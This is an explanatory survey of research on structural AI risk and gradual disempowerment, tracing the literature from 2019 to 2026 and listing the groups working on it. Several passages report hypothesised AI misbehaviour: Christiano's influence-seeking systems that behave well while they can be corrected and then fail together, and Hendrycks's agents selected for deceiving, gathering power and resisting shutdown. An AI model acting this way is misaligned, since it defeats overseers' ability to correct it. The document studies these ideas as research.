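# Research on structural AI risk: who does it, how neglected it is, and how to find work that can change outcomes

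## What structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment mean

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from AI changing incentives and institutions, or from existing incentives and institutions shaping how people build and use AI. Such harm can occur without anyone misusing an AI system or any system malfunctioning. It would largely remain if any one person, company or government behaved differently, because others in the same position would face the same pressures. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe put forward the structural view of AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay for the law and security website Lawfare.

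The structural risk that researchers discuss most is gradual disempowerment. This is the slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Human influence here means people's ability to change what an institution or a society does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest case that this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system plotting to seize power. The case is still mostly argument. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for AI agents, describes structural risks from such agents as "mostly theoretical" and not yet materialised.

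### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 analysts commonly divided the dangers of AI into two kinds. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as when a fraudster imitates a voice or an attacker turns a drone into a mobile bomb. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Governments and laboratories can reduce misuse by restricting access to dangerous tools and punishing offenders, and engineers can reduce accidents by making systems easier to understand and harder to break.

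Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. The chain is often much longer, and there may be better chances to intervene earlier in it. Climate change, for example, fits neither category, because fossil fuels work as intended and most people who burn them mean no harm.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risk by asking whether harm would have been much less likely if one agent had behaved differently, for example if the malicious user had no motive or the engineer had taken more care. If so, misuse or accident is a fair description. If the risk would have stayed basically the same, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

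Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914. Armies travelled to the front by train, on interlocking schedules that required fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. A government that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked facing a full army with only part of its own in place. On this reading, the railways pushed even defensively minded governments towards war, though the trains worked as intended. A more cautious minister would have faced the same pressure to mobilise quickly.

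Historians do not agree that this is what happened. Derrick (2011), *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk at Britain's National Archives, starts from A. J. P. Taylor's claim that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Contributors to a scholarly forum, H-Diplo/ISSF (2017), still treated the "war by timetable" as a disputed question a century later. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, argues more modestly that even if the railways did not lead directly to war, they sped up the competition between France and Germany. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the dispute. The railways show how a technology could raise the risk of war without failing or being misused, but they are weak evidence that this has happened.

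In the other case, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, which would make the crash an ordinary accident. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive car would compare badly with competitors' and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

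The federal investigation partly supports this. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report (covered by Fortune, 2018) found that Uber disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber relied on the human operator to intervene but had not designed the system to alert her. However, the software also recognised the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*, and the software had classed her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) adds that Uber's own braking system was not meant to avoid an imminent collision. Perception failed too,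 so the crash was less purely a matter of incentives than the essay suggested nine months before the board finished its work.

The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the back-up driver's failure to watch the road, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). But the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first.

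The result of the counterfactual test here depends on who counts as one agent. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg's life, but Uber would have kept sending out cars with the same software and the same disabled brake, so the chance of a death somewhere in the test programme would have stayed much the same. If Uber's managers had put safety first, a large part of the risk would have disappeared. Calling the risk structural at the level of the industry would require evidence that Uber's rivals faced the same pressures and would have compromised safety in similar ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to market pressure, but they do not compare firms.

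Because of cases like this one, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author of the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommend treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a fixed list of risks. On this view, the Uber crash was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. People setting priorities then cannot sensibly ask what share of AI risk is structural, but they can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger and how much changing those incentives would reduce it. The post also allows that some risks can arise without malice or incompetence at any point. These are the clearest structural risks, and they include gradual disempowerment.

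### A wide class, with gradual disempowerment as one member

AI and its surroundings influence each other. In the Uber crash, existing pressures shaped an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI shaping its surroundings is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike for it to hit back. AI could help a rival collect and process enough data to track the submarines and missiles that now survive by staying hidden. A state that feared losing them would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI could therefore raise the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

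In that story, human leaders keep their influence and make every decision, but under worse incentives. Nuclear instability is therefore a structural risk and not a form of gradual disempowerment. The same is true of a cyber arms race in which each side rushes to break into the other's networks for fear of being second, and of markets that become monopolies because AI favours large firms.

Later classifications also include such risks but draw the boundary differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for limiting severe harm from highly capable AI, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The paper defines it slightly differently, as a system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, where a system "knows"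 whatever its training has built into it. Mistakes are harms the system could not have foreseen. Structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends and that build up slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

That definition sorts risks by intent and time, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the counterfactual about one agent. The two sets of examples still overlap. DeepMind's list includes AI companions that draw people away from real relationships, more durable dictatorships, weapons that make deniable attacks easier, and a gradual loss of control over political and economic life. The DeepMind researchers leave the whole category out of their plan because they think such problems need tailored approaches and a broader political discussion.

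The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses another term, "systemic risks", for risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make informed choices. It separates these from malicious use and malfunctions. The European Union's AI Act applies the word "systemic" to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", which could include a model that helps someone make a weapon. A funder or researcher who searches for work on "systemic risk" will find both meanings.

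### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. The argument can be laid out as a chain of seven steps, with the status of each step marked.

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly provide what people want. *Observation.* The claim is a rough one. In 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice organisation concedes that these systems also produce wars and pollution, but points out that the human population has grown larger, richer and longer-lived under them.

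2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. *Observation, with an inference about cause.* Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, has stayed near 60% for over a century by Kulveit and colleagues' account. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The inference is that this need is a large part of why institutions treat people well. The best support for it comes from rentier states, which live on revenue such as oil money instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The evidence cannot be much more direct than that, because no society has yet run without human labour.

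3. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all of these roles. *Prediction.* Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave few places to move to. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, found no effect on overall employment and some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

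4. Competition will make the replacement fast and hard to refuse. *Prediction, from a familiar pattern.* A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose ground to one that lets AI decide, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. This is competitive delegation: handing decisions to AI because rivals who do so gain an advantage. Expectations add to the pressure. If firms and students believe that AI will soon do a job, they stop investing in the skills for it, and automation becomes more necessary.

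5. Institutions that no longer depend on people will drift away from what people want. *Prediction.* A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Culture has a similar safeguard to lose. An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline along with them, but one that AI systems spread to each other could survive the damage. AI would also pursue the harmful incentives that already exist, such as the profit in addictive media, more effectively than people do.

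6. Losses in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce each other. *Observation that influence crosses between them; prediction that it will run against people.* The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the same means and a stronger motive.

7. The loss will become too deep to reverse, and in the worst case people will be unable to secure even their basic needs. *Prediction.*

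Step 6 is important because it answers the most natural reply, that voters could tax AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who lived on state payments would no longer fund the state, so they would lose the leverage that taxpayers have had over governments, and the state would gain leverage over them. Redistribution would then protect people only as long as the state kept serving them, at a time when it needed them less. How far this holds is an open question, because citizens might keep control of the state through votes alone, and rentier states are an imperfect guide, since many of them had little democracy to begin with.

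Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through dividends or a basic income, while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for instance because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment, the milder form, is harder to notice because growth figures would be excellent throughout.

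Neither degree is permanent by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic means to restore it. Dependence on AI does not meet that standard by itself. A country can depend on imported fuel for decades and still change supplier. Evidence for steps 3 to 5 would therefore leave step 7 open.

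Gradual disempowerment meets the one-agent test more clearly than the Uber crash does. A company that refuses to delegate decisions to AI loses its market to a competitor that delegates them, and the overall trend continues. A very large actor, or several acting together, could make more difference, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to shared norms and institutions for remedies.

The argument also doesn't depend on AI systems being misaligned. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control of the result. Kulveit and colleagues also call economies and states "misaligned" when they stop serving people, and using the word in both senses can mislead. Training an AI system to follow its owner's wishes addresses misalignment in the usual sense, but it doesn't directly help a society in which most owners have the same reason to hand over control.

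### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Whether structural AI risk deserves money or a career is a separate question from whether the argument for it is sound. 80,000 Hours and others who compare problems usually consider scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it, on the reasoning that an early researcher usually achieves more than one who joins a crowded field. Tractability is how much of the problem additional resources would solve.

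Gradual disempowerment would be an enormous problem if all seven steps held, but 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely its various scenarios are and does not know which interventions would work best. For now, it suggests that the most useful contribution is research to understand the problem better.

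## How the research questions developed from 2019 to 2026

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave researchers a way to recognise structural risk but left most questions about it open. Over the next five years other people, many of whom worked on AI alignment, raised more questions, mostly in forum posts and long working papers. Each tended to coin a new term, and their evidence was largely hypothetical.

### Measurement and competition, 2019 to 2021

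In the forum post *What failure looks like* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise and described two other ways things could go wrong.

In one scenario, Christiano expected easily measured goals to crowd out the others. Trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. A campaign can test messages until it finds one that makes Bob vote for Alice, but it can't use such tests to find out whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers. People could correct the measures for a while, until the corrections became too complex for human reasoning. Since many people would be getting richer, there might never be a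 moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

In the other story, training produces AI systems that seek influence, because a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well in training. These systems would behave well while people could still correct them, and might fail together during a war or serious cyberattack, when people could no longer recover.

Christiano's question of how anyone would notice is still open. But both of his stories describe what happens if developers fail at "intent alignment", meaning they cannot build AI that tries to do what people want. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence even if developers succeeded. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can therefore dismiss much of Christiano's post but still has to answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

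Critch and Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) for computer scientists. They knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction risk from AI at length. Their central concept is prepotence. A technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. AI would not need to match human intelligence to be prepotent. They also listed background conditions that could lead to disaster, including unsafe development races, the economic displacement of people, and "enfeeblement", in which people lose abilities because machines exercise them instead.

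Critch and Krueger sorted 29 research directions by how many people give the instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. Structural problems mostly arise where there are many of both. Only four directions cover that case, while twelve concern one person and one system. The list is a poor guide to priorities because Critch and Krueger deliberately did not rank the directions or argue that extinction was likely.

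A year later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tried to explain why structural risks are so hard to stop. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of who performs which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one person, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it matters little who leads. Changing the whole group's plan can be easier than keeping one person away.

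Critch applied the idea to a story he called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. Automated companies prefer to deal with each other because they negotiate faster, and eventually they supply one another without needing people. They keep producing until they use up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Critch also told a version in which engineers are automated before managers, and another in which banks keep up by automating themselves. Both end the same way, because competition to produce removes whichever firms or countries slow down.

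The three versions agree because Critch wrote the same competitive pressure into all of them, so they illustrate robustness without testing it. A test would have to examine how often firms in real industries held back under such pressure, and what allowed them to. Critch left similar questions open. He asked how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince its firms that a new arrangement was more cooperative. He also complained that almost none of the people who thought technically about extinction risk also thought technically about group dynamics, for instance in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

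### Selection, responsibility and accumulation, 2022 to 2024

By 2022 the field's terms needed clarifying. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by Whittlestone, treats Critch's concept as essentially the same as the idea of structural causes. It also uses the term "non-AI" risks for dangers that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war or monopoly. The label is useful because work on these dangers may need specialists in deterrence or antitrust more than AI researchers.

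A reader of the post objected to calling the Uber crash just an accident, since the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety. The discussion also covered a finer scale used in law, which runs from intent through recklessness and negligence to accident. A co-author of the post replied that the structural category now seemed mostly to add confusion, and that it was enough to remember that harm usually comes from a mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives.

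Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, asked in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* what kind of AI this competition would favour. Natural selection requires variation, traits that persist across generations, and variants that spread at different rates. Hendrycks expects AI agents to meet all three conditions, because companies will customise them, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so on average it does better. Software generations could pass in minutes, and influence would shift towards agents that deceive, gather power and resist being switched off. Some developers might still build altruistic agents, but the others would outcompete them.

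While people choose which agents to buy and copy, selection may favour obedience, much as breeders have favoured tame dogs. Hendrycks's argument depends on a later stage, in which companies have stopped checking their agents because months without a correction made checking look wasteful. Researchers could study inside companies whether oversight lapses in this way, without waiting for more capable AI. Hendrycks proposes shaping agents' goals, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

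Critch and Russell (2023) introduced the question of blame in *TASRA*, which classifies large-scale risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. One of its six types is "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single institution is mainly responsible for the harmful technology. The real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, one of the few actual events in this literature, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes. People repaired the damage afterwards, so the crash supports the claim that harm can arise from interactions between systems much better than the claim that such harm is irreversible.

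Critch and Russell retold the Production Web story and asked what a regulator would have needed. They suggested testing algorithms the way the US Food and Drug Administration tests food and medicines, and making companies report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money. Their proposal for an institution that can monitor interactions among many companies' systems is more important for structural risk, because an auditor who examined trading firms one at a time in 2010 might have found every algorithm working as intended.

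*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questioned the definition of catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord had described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh proposed an alternative "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms, usually classed as AI ethics issues or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold. This gave researchers on present-day harms and researchers on existential risk a reason to care about each other's subject. But unless someone can locate the threshold in advance, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any amount of harm so far.

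### One name in January 2025

By the end of 2024, researchers had written about a possible slow loss of human influence under the names enfeeblement, agent-agnostic processes, diffusion of responsibility and accumulative risk, and Christiano had called it "going out with a whimper". Kulveit and colleagues then brought much of this work together under the term "gradual disempowerment". Krueger, who had written the 2020 agenda with Critch, was one of the six authors.

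*Gradual Disempowerment* made two claims that mattered more than its name. It said that alignment alone would not be enough, which made the subject a separate problem from misalignment, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, which invited other people to work on it. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, under the heading "We Finally Have a Good Paper". He wrote that he had been trying to make a version of the point for some time, with little success.

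Readers interpreted the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment" differently. Some thought the paper was mainly about competition, or that it elaborated on Christiano's influence-seeking systems. A critic who engaged with it at length wrote that he could not hold in his head a model of gradual disempowerment that both made sense to him and matched the paper's claims. Anyone funding work on gradual disempowerment should ask which mechanism the applicant means.

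A shorter version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), then appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Its title is much blunter than that of the original, which had a subtitle referring to "systemic existential risks from incremental AI development". A position paper argues for a view and does not have to report new results. Acceptance meant that machine-learning reviewers thought the argument deserved their field's attention, a clear change from the situation Critch and Krueger had described in 2020, but it was not evidence that the prediction was true.

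### Douglas's list of projects

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, who shares first authorship of the paper with Kulveit, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of projects he wished someone would do. He thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received. He had received seven at his last update.

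The conceptual projects start from a gap in the original argument, which considers one process while holding other AI dangers fixed. In reality they would all develop at once, and a remedy for one danger may worsen another. Douglas gives the example of a government that centralizes AI development in a single national laboratory. He guesses that this would ease the race between developers, and so reduce the risk of misalignment, but would also make a coup more likely and leave citizens weaker against the state. He also wanted someone to develop the strongest version of the main objections, such as the claim that people could keep pace by having AI invest on their behalf, much as savers use index funds.

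Another conceptual project is to work out how much of the problem would remain without competition. Douglas suggests imagining a world government strong enough to regulate all rivalry between firms and states. Its officials would still build coalitions and buy votes, and some technologies, like certain drugs, can make people self-destructive without giving anyone a competitive edge. If much of the problem would remain in that world, limiting competition is only a partial remedy.

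Since then, conceptual work has mostly been about describing a good outcome, which Douglas called his main focus. On 14 July 2025, David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of the 2025 paper, held a workshop with colleagues on "post-AGI civilizational equilibria", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked there whether anyone could compete with "locusts", actors who want to turn all resources into copies of themselves as fast as possible. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that future beings will differ greatly in power, so people should aim for healthy unequal relations like those between parent and child.

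These talks proposed aims, but nobody has yet shown that a society could reach one and stay there. The announcement of the third workshop in the series, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, for May 2026, still included the question of whether any equilibrium preserves human values that bring no competitive advantage. Christiano was due to speak on "a typical, reasonably-good future". Meanwhile, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* challenged the first step of the argument by questioning whether present institutions serve people well enough for there to be working feedback to lose. If they do not, a society may already be bad at noticing the problem, and proposals that rely on its ability to correct itself rest on a false assumption.

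Douglas proposed two kinds of project for social scientists. Many models of a post-AGI economy assume that property rights hold, so he wanted studies of when property, currency and legal rights have broken down and what keeps them stable now. He also wanted histories of how power shifted in particular cases, including Company rule in India, Meiji Japan and the mostly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. Norway may be the most useful case on his list because, unlike many rentier states, it was a democracy before it found oil. If its citizens kept their influence because their institutions came first, the order of events matters a great deal for AI.

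Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, has begun studying the history. At the July 2025 workshop, he spoke about how technology has led to the erosion of welfare in the past, drawing on work with Dafoe. This is relevant to how states treat people they no longer need, but it doesn't answer Douglas's question about Norway, or the more general question of what kept property and legal rights in place when the people who relied on them lost their economic importance.

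Indicators were the topic Douglas most wished he could work on, though he admitted he was making no effort to. The work would involve deciding which features of the world to track, how to forecast them, and how to stop institutions from gaming them once they mattered. Governments are an awkward audience for these indicators, because a government may gain from reducing its citizens' influence. Douglas also thinks rules against disempowerment are "basically doomed" in the long term but crucial in the short term, and good rules would need indicators to show where the barriers should go.

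Since then, the main difficulty has been interpreting the measurements. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many proposed metrics count how much people use AI, not whether they gain or lose by it. If every programmer had AI write all their code, some would control far more than before and others would have nothing left to decide. The post suggests adding interviews and other social research to the usage figures. Nobody has established an indicator that rises when AI gives people influence and falls when it takes influence away, which would answer much of Christiano's 2019 question.

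By 2025, researchers could already run simulations with hundreds of AI agents. Douglas wanted to know how ideas spread among such agents, which ideas their interactions favour, and whether a group can escape a bad but stable arrangement. Work on groups of agents has grown quickly, though much of it was done for other reasons. The ICLR Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026) include benchmarks for cooperation between coding agents and for safety risks in game-theoretic settings. One title, "AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents", comes close to stating the worry behind gradual disempowerment, that a whole can behave worse than its parts. It is not yet known whether findings from a few hundred language models apply to a society that also contains people, laws and property.

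Formal theory is the most ambitious part of the list. Douglas would like a mathematics of agents made up of other agents. Such a theory could describe how a state and its citizens shape each other. One test would be to explain formally why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power. He suspects the full solution is very hard and may have to wait for trustworthy AI to find it.

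The attempts so far are narrower. RAND has modelled the delegation of decisions to AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) links three processes in equations that describe change over time. First, AI systems that allocate attention push officials towards visible crises and away from slow dangers. The repeated crises then use up the staff and money that institutions need for long-term judgement. Finally, the values written into the AI systems stay fixed while people's values change. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years. If people can contest AI decisions, and rules guarantee some attention to high-impact problems, this decline takes 25 to 35 years.

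Those figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. No society has been governed this way, so nobody has measured how fast its institutions would weaken. The irreversibility also depends on the assumption that institutions acting rationally would never pay to rebuild lost expertise, but states have sometimes rebuilt neglected capacities after a war or pandemic exposed the consequences. Sahoo's more durable contribution is the point that safeguards relying on human expertise may fail once that expertise is gone.

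The last group of projects aims at AI that complements people. Douglas proposed benchmarks that score a person and an AI working together, better interfaces for working together, and research on how using AI changes its users. He noted that training a model to ask questions at the right moment is harder than training it to make users believe it did what they wanted, and that tests with live users are expensive.

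A commenter under the list doubted that this would help, since full automation would arrive soon afterwards. Douglas replied that the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable, and that good tools for such pairs might draw investment away from replacing workers. The commenter answered that more useful AI attracts more investment in AI generally, and that the best way to help users is often to improve the same general abilities that later replace them. They disagree about how much progress in AI that assists people carries over to AI that replaces them. A developer could test part of this by training one model for joint work with people and another for independent work, then comparing both on each kind of task. Until someone does, the case for using complementary AI to buy time rests on intuition.

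### A conference workshop and the evening news, 2026

On 26 April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, hosted a Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop in Rio de Janeiro. It was separate from the series Duvenaud helped to start. The workshop's organisers, who included Donato Crisostomi and Emanuele Rodolà of Sapienza University of Rome, asked on its website, P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026), "Assuming AGI becomes widely available, what research remains relevant?"

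The workshop focused mostly on questions about science itself, such as how human understanding can keep pace with automated research and who will check its results. P-AGI's *Call For Papers* also invited proposals on governance, machine consciousness and computational creativity. Sohl-Dickstein (2026) gave one of the invited talks, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene*. In effect, the workshop dealt with the disempowerment of researchers, and much less with that of workers or citizens. It is good evidence that the subject interests machine-learning researchers, but its papers ran to four pages at most and it published no proceedings, so it is unlikely to contain settled results.

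The idea had reached general readers by then. In 2025 Duvenaud wrote an opinion piece for The Guardian about how AI could make people irrelevant (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Are humans becoming obsolete?*). But news coverage of AI catastrophe still tended towards more dramatic dangers. In September 2026 *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press overview published by ABC News, introduced the subject with engineered disease, nuclear war and a planet of paper-clip factories.

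On 19 October CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), an article devoted to gradual disempowerment that included the researchers' message that the time to prepare is now. By the following evening CBS News had added a video on the subject. The reporter, Shaun Raviv, holds a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for news coverage of AI. The article therefore shows that the idea can reach a national audience, but it is weaker evidence about whether newsrooms would cover it without such funding.

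## Who does the research and who pays for it

Work on structural AI risk still happens mostly in small teams that also study other things. *Gradual Disempowerment* listed six authors and seven institutions in January 2025. Kulveit worked at the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague, and Douglas at Telic Research. The other institutions were AI groups in Toronto and Montreal, the forecasting site Metaculus, a non-profit called the AI Objectives Institute, and ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Douglas has since joined ACS as a senior researcher, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

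### The teams and what they produce

Most of the sizes in the table below come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an intuitive guess. Each figure covers all of an organisation's work, so it is an upper limit on how many people there study structural risk.

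| Organisation | Main question | Method | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Research, Prague | How could people lose influence as AI replaces them, and how do AI systems influence each other? | Theory, history, economic models, experiments on language models | 5 in 2025 |
| Forethought, Oxford | How can society get through very fast AI progress without a small group seizing power? | Essays, growth models, policy proposals | 14 in 2026, of whom 9 are researchers |
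| David Duvenaud, Toronto | Which outcomes after AGI could be both good and stable? | Workshops, theory | Not estimated |
| David Krueger's group, Montreal | How could AI cause human extinction or disempowerment? | Machine-learning research, position papers | 15 in 2025 |
| RAND | When is it wise to hand decisions to AI? | Mathematical models, policy analysis | Not estimated |
| Formation Research | How could AI make a bad state of affairs permanent? | Research on lock-in | 2 in 2025 |
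| AI Objectives Institute | How can AI help groups of people pursue what they want? | Research, tools for public deliberation | 16 in 2025 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | How can AI systems and people cooperate in large numbers? | Grants to researchers | Not estimated |
| Windfall Trust | How could everyone share the gains from AI? | Policy research | Not estimated |
| UK AI Security Institute | How dangerous are advanced AI systems, and what would protect the public? | Tests of AI models, government research | 75 in 2025 |
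| Anthropic Institute | How is AI changing work, security and society? | Usage data, surveys, tests of AI models | About 30 in 2026 |

Some of these figures are out of date. McAleese gave Forethought 8 staff in 2025, and Forethought's *About us* page now lists 14. McAleese also placed Krueger's group in Cambridge, though Krueger had given a Montreal address on the January 2025 paper. McAleese classed the group's work as safety research on reinforcement learning. McAleese classed 50 of the UK institute's 75 staff as evaluators of AI systems, and few of those 50 are likely to study institutions.

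In October 2025, ACS Research's *ACS is hiring* advertised for a gradual disempowerment fellow, who could choose between economic modelling, historical analysis and theories of interaction among many agents. A second post was for studying how ideologies spread between AI systems, which is close to one of the projects Douglas had proposed in May. The contracts ran for one or two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area and paid between $80,000 and $300,000. ACS also warned applicants that some of its topics lack "great feedback loops", which means researchers may work for years without learning whether they are right. That is a serious drawback for someone starting a career.

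Forethought is best known for studying how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup. Someone would have to intend a coup, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test this risk is closer to misuse than to structural risk. One topic of interest listed in Forethought's *Careers*, how people should hand over tasks to AI systems, is much closer to gradual disempowerment. But Forethought's *William MacAskill*, a list of its co-founder's articles, shows that in 2026 he wrote mainly about the character of AI systems, ethics, and what an international AGI project should look like. Counting all nine Forethought researchers as working on gradual disempowerment would greatly overstate the effort going into it.

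Forethought does more than most of these groups to get its ideas used. One staff member drafts policy proposals and develops ways to check AI systems for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group. Forethought's *Donate* reports that its staff also advise people at leading AI companies and that its research influenced 80,000 Hours' ranking of the world's most pressing problems. Forethought makes these claims in a fundraising appeal, but they are specific enough for a donor to check.

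80,000 Hours lists ACS, Forethought, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the research organisation Rethink Priorities as places to do research on gradual disempowerment. Rethink Priorities has a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026, but that also pays for work on global health and animal welfare, and its AI strategy programme is new.

Economists who study transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the economy as much as industrialisation did, have begun to join AI companies. Anton Korinek has taken leave from the University of Virginia to lead research at Anthropic on how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, who studied AI's economic effects at OpenAI, has joined Anthropic to connect its economic research to how it trains its models.

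### The Anthropic Institute

Korinek and Hitzig were founding hires at the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the institute in March 2026 to study how powerful AI affects society and to publish what it learns. It formed the institute by merging three teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of their abilities, the Societal Impacts team studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the institute.

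The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported that the think tank had around 30 staff, drawn from the three teams. The launch therefore brought only a few new researchers to the subject, though Anthropic has said it will hire more and is starting work on forecasting and the legal system.

In May the institute published its research agenda, Anthropic's *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026). It contains 35 questions in four areas:

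- **Economic diffusion** (12 questions) is about who adopts AI, what it does to firms and jobs, and how to share the gains.
- **Threats and resilience** (6 questions) covers AI's use in hacking, biological weapons, war and surveillance, and how quickly defences can catch up.
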